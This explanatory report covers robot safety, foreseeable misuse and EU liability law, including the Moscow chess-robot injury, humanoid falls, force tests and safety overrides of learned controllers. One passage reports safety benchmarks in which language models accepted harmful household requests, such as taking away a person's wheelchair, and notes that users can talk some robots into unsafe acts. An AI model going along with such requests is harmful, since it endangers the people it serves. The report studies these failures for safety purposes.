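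Both men stressed how unusual the accident was, and the robot had played many earlier matches without incident. That record is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the press that injured Iliades.

The rule was to let the robot finish its move, which is harder to follow than it sounds. A chess player may normally reply as soon as the opponent has moved. To capture a piece, though, a robot arm probably has to lift it off the board and then make a second movement to put its own piece on the empty square. A boy who saw his piece disappear could reasonably have thought the robot's turn was over. If the arm was also moving between three boards, it would have been even harder to tell when it had finished with his.

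Smagin was probably right about what the boy did, but the rule gave very little protection because it relied on an excited seven-year-old to wait while his fingers were within reach of a gripper strong enough to break them. ISO 12100 lists children's behaviour as something designers should foresee, and this robot played against children at a tournament.

### Which safeguard would have been enough?

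A slower gripper would have given the boy more time to pull his hand away. But a slow motor can squeeze as hard as a fast one, so a lower speed alone wouldn't have protected a finger already between the jaws.

Presence detection is better because it deals with the early move itself. A camera or a light curtain could keep the arm from starting a movement while a hand is over the board. Stopping an arm that is already moving is harder. The robot in the earlier example took 0.4 seconds to react and brake. In that time, a hand moving at the 2.0 metres per second that ISO assumes covers 0.8 metres, more than the width of a chessboard, so the boy could have reached the gripper before it stopped. If the gripper has already closed on a finger, stopping it doesn't release the finger.

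Limiting the force would have been enough to prevent the fracture. A heavy chess king weighs about 100 grams, or 1 newton. If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, each of the gripper's two jaws has to press with 1/(2 × 0.3) = 1.7 N to hold it. Five times that force, to allow for quick movements, is less than 10 N. Half of the adults in the Mainz tests felt pain at the pad of the index finger by 58 N. Nobody has measured a threshold for children, but 10 N is roughly the weight of a litre of water and is very unlikely to break a bone.

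The arm needs a force limit too, in case it presses a finger against the board, and the gripper should open when it closes on something that isn't the width of a chess piece. Both measures work whether the child is impatient or confused, or has never heard the rule. The designer could also remove the hazard by having a magnet under the board move the pieces.

### Children who attack a robot on purpose

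The boy in Moscow was trying to play chess, but other children have mistreated robots on purpose. In a Japanese shopping mall, children insulted a social robot, repeatedly blocked its way and sometimes kicked and punched it. Researchers watched for 13 days and interviewed 23 children who had done this. Most said they did it because they were curious about how the robot would react or because they enjoyed it. About half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing.

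Omron, as described in the first section, assumed that designers need not plan for people tampering out of curiosity. That may be reasonable in a factory staffed by adults, but children are predictably curious. The children's answers also suggest that a robot that cries out or asks them to stop may make things worse, since many of them want a reaction.

The researchers had already tried making the robot leave before the trouble started:

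1. They recorded when abuse happened and built a statistical model of the risk, based on how long children had been interacting with the robot, how many people were around and whether adults were among them.
2. A simulator predicted where the people nearby would walk next.
3. The robot's planner compared possible routes and chose one with a lower predicted risk of abuse, which in practice often led it towards adults or busier areas.

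In trials in the mall, children abused the robot less often when it used this planner. The method has the advantage of not relying on children to obey rules. But in an empty corridor the robot has no adults to move towards, and escaping from children takes time away from its job.

Another team built a robot with a shell. When children treated it roughly, it pulled in its head and limbs and stopped interacting for a while. When the pause was a suitable length, this reduced abuse without making the children lose interest, probably because hitting the robot stopped the fun.

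The mall robot stood on wheels, so a shove mostly threatened the robot. Shoving a two-legged robot can bring it down on the child.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

Cutting the power usually makes a robot arm bolted to the floor safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall, because the robot needs its motors to stay upright. *Beyond the Collision*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

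The average humanoid robot is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE. Prather and Keller found that all but two of the makes they surveyed have hard outer surfaces, and they warn that a falling robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

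The speed of the fall is easy to estimate if the robot topples stiffly, like a plank of length L. When it has tilted by an angle θ, its head is moving at

v = √(3gL(1 − cos θ))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. When the head of a 1.63-metre robot has dropped to a height of 1 metre, about as tall as a four-year-old, cos θ is 1/1.63 and the speed is 4.3 metres per second. ISO/TS 15066 permits no blow to the head at any speed. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the robot takes only about a second to fall that far.

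A person also has to stay farther away from a robot that might fall. In the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring, a walking person had to stay 1.14 metres from the robot. If the robot might topple towards them when it stops, adding its height raises that distance to 2.77 metres, which few kitchens have room for. The distance is greater still if the person keeps walking while the robot falls.

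The robot can instead keep its motors on, take a step to recover its balance, and crouch or sit until switching it off can no longer make it fall. This works for an ordinary stop, such as when somebody comes too close, but not if the battery is empty or the balancing software has failed. A robot that is hitting someone still needs an emergency button that cuts the power, so the designer has to provide both that and a controlled stop, and make it obvious to a frightened bystander which is which.

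Another option is to put the arms and upper body on a heavy wheeled base that stays upright without power. This fits ISO's definition of inherently safe design, and a robot that works on flat floors loses little by having no legs.

### What a small humanoid does when it hits someone

Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a guide from a German research institute, contains some of the few published measurements of how hard a humanoid robot hits. In each test, the researchers had a Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram Chinese humanoid 132 centimetres tall, hit a force gauge at least three times.

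| Test | Average peak force |
|---|---|
| Hand swings down about 30 cm in 0.7 s | 190 N |
| The same swing in half the time | About 500 N |
| Robot walks into the gauge at about 1 m/s, hand first | 220 N |
| Knee first | 420 N |
| Chest first | 510 N |
| Belly first | 530 N |

The guide's pain limit for a blow to the hand is 280 N. The slow swing hits with much less force than that, and the otherwise identical fast swing hits with much more.

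The walking results overstate the force on some parts of the body. The gauge's spring had a stiffness of 75 N/mm, ISO's value for a hand, while ISO's value for a chest is 25 N/mm. In ISO's model the force is proportional to the square root of the stiffness, so 510 N on the gauge corresponds to about 290 N on an adult's chest. That is close to ISO's 2016 limit for a blow to the chest, which is well above the force at which pain begins. A small child standing in front of the same robot might be hit in the face, which is stiffer and more sensitive than the chest.

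Fraunhofer IPA expects injuries from the lighter collisions with this robot to heal but warns that larger, heavier humanoids could cause permanent harm. Its advice includes training everyone around the robot in how to behave, using tables as barriers and wearing safety shoes. Unlike a factory, a family with a toddler can't do all of this.

### Movements that nobody programmed

An integrator who programs a robot arm knows its path and can measure the force wherever it might touch someone. Many general-purpose robots instead use a learned controller, a model trained on examples that turns camera images and a spoken request into movement. The same request can produce a different movement if someone shifts the table, so the integrator has no fixed list of movements to assess. The integrator has to assess the maximum speed, force and reach the robot could have, whatever the model does.

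Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoids, has tested one such model in 30 homes where it had not trained. The robots completed 237 of 420 household tasks, or 56%, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). A failure can be harmless, such as standing still in front of a dishwasher, or dangerous, such as dropping a pan of hot oil. For safety, the important number is how many of the 183 failures were dangerous.

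Whether a robot's action is dangerous can also depend on its surroundings. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The robot's speed and force could be the same in both cases.

Spoken instructions cause another problem because anyone can give them. An integrator can lock a factory robot's program with a password, but a visitor or a four-year-old may give instructions to a robot in a living room.

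*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to handle this in a medical robot, a two-armed prototype that supports patients who can't keep still in the position needed for a breast X-ray. Either the patient or the radiographer can stop the robot by saying "stop", but only the radiographer can approve moving on to the next step, which also requires the correct posture and confirmation that the system is ready.

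The analysis behind this design is useful for other robots too. Stefanakos and colleagues found that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misunderstanding what the robot was doing, even though no part had failed. The Moscow accident fits that description. One of their methods is to go through each of the robot's actions and ask what happens if it comes too early, too late, not at all, when it isn't wanted or with the wrong value. If the chess robot's operators had asked what would happen when a player moved too early, they would have found the problem quickly.

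### A simple program that overrules the learned one

The usual remedy is to let the learned controller choose movements but add a separate, much simpler safety function that can override it, as in Althoff and Thumm's safety programs. The function runs on its own hardware and compares each command and the robot's measured state with fixed limits on speed, force, reach and distance to people. If the robot would exceed a limit, the function slows or stops it.

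Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues that a safety function must behave predictably even when the AI misperceives its surroundings. Engineers can test a short program with fixed limits far more thoroughly than a model with billions of learned numbers, and nothing people say to the robot can change the program's speed limit. A function that capped the chess robot's grip at 10 N would have protected the boy even if a learned controller had been badly wrong.

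The approach has three serious limits. On a two-legged robot, the safety function has to bring the robot down gently instead of just cutting the power. This requires software that keeps a moving body balanced, so the safety software is no longer simple. A wheeled base avoids most of this difficulty.

A simple function also offers only limited protection from hot water. It can stop the robot from moving a full kettle above a set speed, but to recognize a hand under the spout it needs the kind of image recognition whose errors it was supposed to guard against. The designer can still prevent some of these accidents with crude restrictions, such as not letting the robot carry boiling liquids in a home with children.

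The third limit is what the sensors can detect, as with reachable sets. A child lying on the floor behind a sofa is harder to detect than a technician standing in an aisle.

In autumn 2025 Fraunhofer IPA noted that humanoids had no certified safety functions like those of robot arms built for contact with people. It recommended adding the usual limits on joint speed, force and working space, and making sure everyone has a way to stop the robot within reach.

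### Testing whether robot models refuse

Fixed limits can't account for context, so researchers also test whether the models recognize danger. In 2025 Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published ASIMOV, a set of test questions based partly on hospital reports of injuries. With written rules of behaviour, known as a constitution, the models' answers matched people's judgements about which actions were acceptable at most 84.3% of the time.

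SafeAgentBench, by Sheng Yin and colleagues, tests models that plan chores in a simulated home. The most cautious system refused only 10% of the dangerous tasks that were described in detail. Andrew Hundt and colleagues (2025) asked language models about requests that a household robot might receive, and the models accepted requests to take a wheelchair or crutch away from the person who needed it.

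These tests used text or simulations, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do. The tests also measure how a model responds to plainly stated dangerous requests, but users can talk some robots into unsafe acts that the robots would otherwise refuse.

Even a perfect score would not rule out accidents like the one in Moscow. The chess robot's task was to move a chess piece, which no model should refuse. The danger came from when and where the robot moved it, so a test for that danger has to include people's hands on the board.

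### Two unfinished standards

ISO 10218 leaves out robots that the public can reach, and the other existing standards don't fully fill the gap. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO said that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and that the service robot standard doesn't apply in industry. Prather and Keller add that most robot standards assume a machine that stays upright without having to balance.

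The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It deals with intended use and with misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. By June 2026 it was a committee draft. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. Fraunhofer IPA expects publication in 2028.

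ISO 25785-1, the first standard for balancing robots, will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover homes or shops. The people in these workplaces are adults whom the employer can train, which makes them easier to keep safe than the public. A second part of the standard, for integrators, will follow separately.

Robots in homes and public places fall under ISO 13482 instead. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a revised edition that accounts for physical contact between robots and people and will replace the 2014 edition. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, and it was still awaiting approval in June 2026. A separate working draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to collect the requirements common to both fields. It states that people of any age or ability may use service robots,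 so designers can't rely on everyone to follow a procedure.

Until these standards are ready, Fraunhofer IPA says, manufacturers can use requirements from existing ones but have to document which they have adopted. It also says the lack of a standard increases the legal risk for manufacturers, integrators and operators. Academic research won't quickly make up for the missing standards either. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety and far fewer about standards.

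According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a Chinese government draft proposes setting at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on safety and on how to test robots' abilities. The government is also promoting regular use of humanoids by the end of 2026, and the capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand. Companies may therefore have many robots in use before the standards exist.

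The same could happen elsewhere. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that companies expect humanoids to work outside their safety cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI, who says that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting data on unexpected situations. iMerit would profit from more data collection, but Cass is right that a polished demonstration shows little about rare events. He also argues, correctly, that a robot has to rely on collision avoidance only when something has already gone wrong, which is the best reason to have it.

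### The lawsuit by a former safety engineer

One of the few detailed descriptions of safety work inside a humanoid robot company comes from a lawsuit, and the company denies that description. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in a California federal court on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

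In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Landymore reports that Gruendel says he measured the Figure 02 robot's impact forces at twenty times the threshold of pain. By his estimate, they were more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. Gruendel also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in its steel door and narrowly missed an employee. He alleges that the chief engineer removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked.

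Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court. According to Modern Robotics, no trial had tested any of the allegations by early December 2026.

Even if the comparison with the pain threshold is accurate, it would need to specify the body part and the robot's speed. ISO's limits range from 65 N for a clamped face to 440 N for a blow to the thigh, so twenty times the threshold could mean 1,300 to 8,800 N. Fraunhofer IPA's much smaller robot more than doubled its force when it moved twice as fast. A robot's strongest possible blow is still the right thing to measure when a learned controller chooses the movements, unless a separate safety function reliably prevents that blow.

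Figure 02 has worked for 11 months at a BMW plant in the United States, where the employer could decide who went near it. Figure's founder wants a robot in every home. According to the law firm DDG, Gruendel recommended keeping a certified emergency-stop system and complained that the company had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. If he is right about the records, Figure lacked the information that would be most useful before placing its robots among untrained people.

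## European law on foreseeable misuse from 2026

European Union law requires manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse before they sell a machine. By contrast, ISO standards are voluntary, and American courts usually consider foreseeable misuse only after someone has been hurt. Three EU laws deal with foreseeable misuse, and their main dates fall between 2026 and 2028.

| Law | What it governs | Main date |
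|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation after an injury | Covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | The design of machines | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | AI systems, including some in machines | AI rules for machinery due by 2 August 2028 |

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It covers most machines but not ordinary cars. Its definition of misuse is almost the same as ISO's and also depends on "readily predictable human behaviour". Manufacturers must include such misuse in the risk assessment and reduce the risks in the same three-step order.

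Manufacturers must also design the machine to "prevent abnormal use if such use would engender a risk". No design can prevent all such use, since somebody can always climb a fence, for example. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the regulation requires the machine to come as close as possible.

Several detailed rules address faults that contributed to the accidents in earlier sections:

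- Safeguards must "not be easy to by-pass". Where possible, people should be able to do essential work without removing or disabling them.
- Manufacturers must take steps to prevent jams. If jams are still likely, they must, when appropriate, supply the devices and tools for clearing them safely.
- A machine may restart automatically only if this doesn't create a hazardous situation, as it did on Press Number 25.
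- Stop controls must also be able to stop connected machines that would be dangerous if they kept running.

Most of these duties already existed under the 2006 directive. The newer rules cover machines that share space with people, drive themselves or learn.

Where people and machines share a space, manufacturers must adapt their protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress to the way the two work together. The regulation leaves numerical limits on force and speed to standards. A machine that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

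The rules on learning apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers must assess the hazards they can foresee from the way they intend the machine to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within "its defined task and movement space", however much the machine learns. This requirement resembles a simple safety program that overrides a learned controller. It suits a robot arm better than a household robot, because a household robot's task may be whatever somebody asks for.

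If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting people, an independent body must take part in the assessment. This requirement may not cover a model that learns its behaviour from thousands of images before sale and never changes afterwards, because it isn't clear whether such a model counts as "self-evolving".

### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendments

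The AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules to AI systems it classes as high-risk. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Providers of high-risk systems have to evaluate the risks of such misuse throughout the system's life. They also have to design the system so that human supervisors can remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, as Uber's test operator did.

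The AI Act's definition is broader than the one for machinery because it also covers misuse involving other systems. For example, it could apply if a warehouse's scheduling software sends a robot into an aisle that the robot's manufacturer never intended it to use, even though no person's behaviour was involved.

Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery into a group of products that are subject to only a few of the act's articles. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, reports in its news item *Digital Omnibus on AI* that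 the change was contentious for a long time and came at short notice.

The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, so the act's duties on misuse will apply again through the Machinery Regulation. But the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over doesn't include the act's broader definition of misuse, so the Commission could keep the Machinery Regulation's narrower one. Even then, the Machinery Regulation separately requires manufacturers to assess risks from machines that work together.

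The delay matters more after a product is sold. The Machinery Regulation already requires manufacturers to foresee misuse, but the AI Act would go further by requiring them to monitor products in use and report serious incidents. This would help manufacturers learn about misuse they had not predicted.

The amendments also changed which AI counts as a "safety component", a term that helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A program that detects people so that a robot can stop clearly qualifies, but a route planner is harder to classify. Under the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, systems meant only to optimise performance have no safety function, yet the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people.

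From 2 December 2026, the same law bans providers from marketing AI systems that can foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, these safeguards must account for people getting round them "without significant technical modification". Similarly, ISO requires designers to expect people to defeat an interlock with coins or adhesive tape.

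### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) determines when a manufacturer must compensate an injured person. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. The previous rules, from 1985, still apply to older products.

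Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A directive binds governments, so an injured worker in a state that misses the deadline generally can't rely on it directly against a company, but the courts there have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

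Software now counts as a product. DataGuidance, a regulatory information service, notes that the directive treats developers of software, including AI, as manufacturers.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", among other things. The Commission's 2022 proposal, which appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, said "use and misuse". The final article dropped "misuse", but a recital still includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine user losing concentration or the behaviour of children.

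The recital could affect people who take shortcuts, because a judge may find a deliberate shortcut unreasonable even if it was easy to foresee. Michigan's Supreme Court treated foreseeability and reasonableness as separate questions in the Iliades case, whereas the recital combines them. However, recitals only guide interpretation, and the defect test also includes the safety that the law requires. The Machinery Regulation requires protection against predictable misuse, whether or not the misuse is reasonable.

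The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use also helps the claimant. If proof is excessively difficult, a court may require only that a defect was likely. Manufacturers can try to rebut these presumptions.

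A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. But if someone else contributed, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount and has to recover a share from the other party under national law. Under this rule, McGee's 67% of the fault would not have reduced the compensation Tesla owed the bystanders.

The employer's duties come from other laws. A 1989 EU directive makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of the work, and the workers' own duties do not remove that responsibility. Compensation from the employer depends on national law. In Germany, for example, statutory insurance pays injured workers regardless of fault, and they can rarely sue their employer. The insurer can take over a worker's claim against the manufacturer.

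### A worker steps over a painted line

Suppose a mobile robot carries parcels to a conveyor in a European warehouse. The equipment went on the market in spring 2027, in a country that had transposed the directive. An integrator connected the robot to the conveyor, set its route and speed, and painted a yellow line around its lane. Workers are supposed to press a stop button on a pillar before crossing the line.

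A parcel jams at the end of the conveyor. A worker steps over the line without pressing the button and bends down to free it. The robot comes round the end of a rack at 1.5 metres per second, and its laser scanner detects her only 0.9 metres ahead. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 1.2 metres to stop. It hits her at about 0.95 metres per second and breaks her ankle.

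Under the Machinery Regulation, a self-driving machine must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or detect people and obstacles. Both may be necessary, depending on the risk assessment. A painted line seems to be neither a guard nor a protective device, because it can't hold anyone back or stop the robot. It only informs people, which is the last of the three steps for reducing risk.

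The robot has a scanner, but at that corner it detects people too late. The regulation also requires a self-driving machine's movement to take into account the risks of the area where it works. At 1 metre per second, the robot would have stopped in 0.63 metres and not touched her. The integrator chose the speed and put the stop button too far from a place where parcels were likely to jam.

The integrator would therefore probably bear most of the responsibility. The regulation has no separate category for integrators, but a company that joins machines so that they function "as an integral whole" is the manufacturer of the whole. The robot's own manufacturer would share the responsibility if it failed to tell the integrator how far the robot travels before it stops.

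The employer would have to show that it trained workers and checked whether they used the button. The worker knew the rule she broke, but she broke it by taking an obvious shortcut to do her job. If a court put her losses at €100,000 and reduced her compensation by 20% for her own fault, she could claim the full €80,000 from the integrator, even if the employer had also been careless.

The AI Act would add almost nothing here, because an ordinary laser scanner isn't AI. If the robot used a learned camera system to detect people, the Machinery Regulation might require an independent assessment, but the new AI requirements might not yet apply to a robot sold in 2027.

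The table shows how responsibility would probably shift if one fact changed. "Manufacturer" means the company that made the robot.

| Changed fact | Manufacturer | Integrator | Employer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors knew about the shortcut | Same | Same, or more if it knew too | More | Less |
| The worker taped over the scanner and the robot kept driving | More | Less | More if the tape was easy to see | More |
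| A supervisor switched the scanner off with a password | Less | Less | Much more | Less if she didn't know |
| The manufacturer's update changed the route | Much more | Less | More if it ignored a warning | Less |
| The employer changed the route itself | Depends on what the robot allowed | Less | More | Less |

#### A known shortcut

If workers step over the line ten times a shift while supervisors watch, the employer has accepted the practice. This reduces an individual worker's fault, since she was doing what everyone did.

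The test is whether the behaviour was readily predictable, so the integrator can't defend itself by saying that nobody told it about the shortcut. If the employer did tell it, the integrator's position is worse, because it counts as the manufacturer of the whole installation, and a manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine breaks the regulation must correct the problem immediately. An email about people crossing the line could give the integrator such a reason.

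#### A disabled scanner

Taping over a scanner's window is a simple and predictable way to defeat it. The regulation requires protective devices to stay fully effective or give a stop command, so a robot that keeps driving when its scanner is covered probably has a design defect. The worker would still lose more of her compensation than in the original case, and perhaps all of it, because she disabled the device that would have protected her. If a colleague had taped over the scanner without telling her, the colleague's act would not reduce what the manufacturer owed her.

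If a supervisor instead uses a password to switch the scanner off, the employer would bear most of the responsibility. The manufacturer made this hard to do, and the regulation requires the machine to record evidence of changes to its software or configuration, which should include this one. The manufacturer should still ask why the supervisor did it. If the scanner stopped the robot twenty times a shift for empty boxes, the supervisor had a strong incentive to switch it off.

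#### An update that changed the route

If an overnight update sent the robot past the end of the conveyor for the first time, the worker's mistake would be much easier to excuse, because stepping over the line there had been harmless the day before.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from a software update under their control. If the robot's manufacturer sent the update, it would therefore be the main target of a claim.

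If the employer drew the new route on a tablet, it matters whether the manufacturer had planned for this. A robot that lets customers choose its routes should be safe on every route it accepts, for example by slowing down automatically at blind corners. But if the employer's programmers bypassed the robot's limits, they may have made a "substantial modification". This is a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that adds a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain extra protective measures. The employer would then take on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine, including a new risk assessment.

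Records could help settle who changed a machine and how. The European Union's machinery regulation requires logs of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload, and logs of self-evolving machines' safety decisions for one year. But injured people have three years to sue under the liability directive, so the decision logs may be gone before a claim begins. The regulation also says the logs are "exclusively" for showing authorities that the machine complies. A company might cite that word to resist handing them over in a compensation case, although the directive lets courts order disclosure.

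### What industry and unions want

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (September 2025), four associations of equipment makers asked for more time. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they wanted to delay the AI rules until at least 24 months after the Commission finished its guidance, because the meaning of "self-evolving" was unclear. They also wanted to delay the cybersecurity rules until 11 December 2027, when a separate EU cybersecurity law takes full effect.

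In early 2026, the associations dropped their request about AI but kept the one about cybersecurity. They estimated that compliance would cost more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the common technical base of a family of machines. *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the machine tool makers' association CECIMO, adds that the relevant standards would not arrive until late 2026 and that small firms would suffer most.

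That last point is plausible. A cost of €1 million adds €100 to the price of each robot if a company sells 10,000, but €20,000 if it sells 50. Late standards are also a problem, because companies finish their designs long before a machine goes on sale. But these objections concern software and cybersecurity, and the associations weren't asking to postpone the duty to plan for foreseeable misuse, which manufacturers have had for years.

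In November 2025, the European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay to the rules. It argued that AI with a safety function is high-risk for good reason and needs an independent assessment, and that companies that had not prepared since the EU announced the rules would not do so with more time. The second argument is unfair to companies that were waiting for the standards, but the confederation is right that a delay would have left workers relying on the manufacturers' own judgement.

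Consumer groups have been more concerned with liability. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, had campaigned for manufacturers to bear the burden of proof. The directive does not require this, which matters most when an injured person can't tell why a machine acted as it did. The disclosure rule will help only if the company kept useful records.

The unions' demand for independent assessment would not have helped the warehouse worker. Her robot had an ordinary scanner, and mobile robots are not on the regulation's list of machines that need special assessment, so the integrator could have approved its own installation, including the painted line. The Commission can add machines to the list, based partly on accidents and serious "close calls" that member states report every five years. Harmless shortcuts like stepping over the line are unlikely to appear in those reports.
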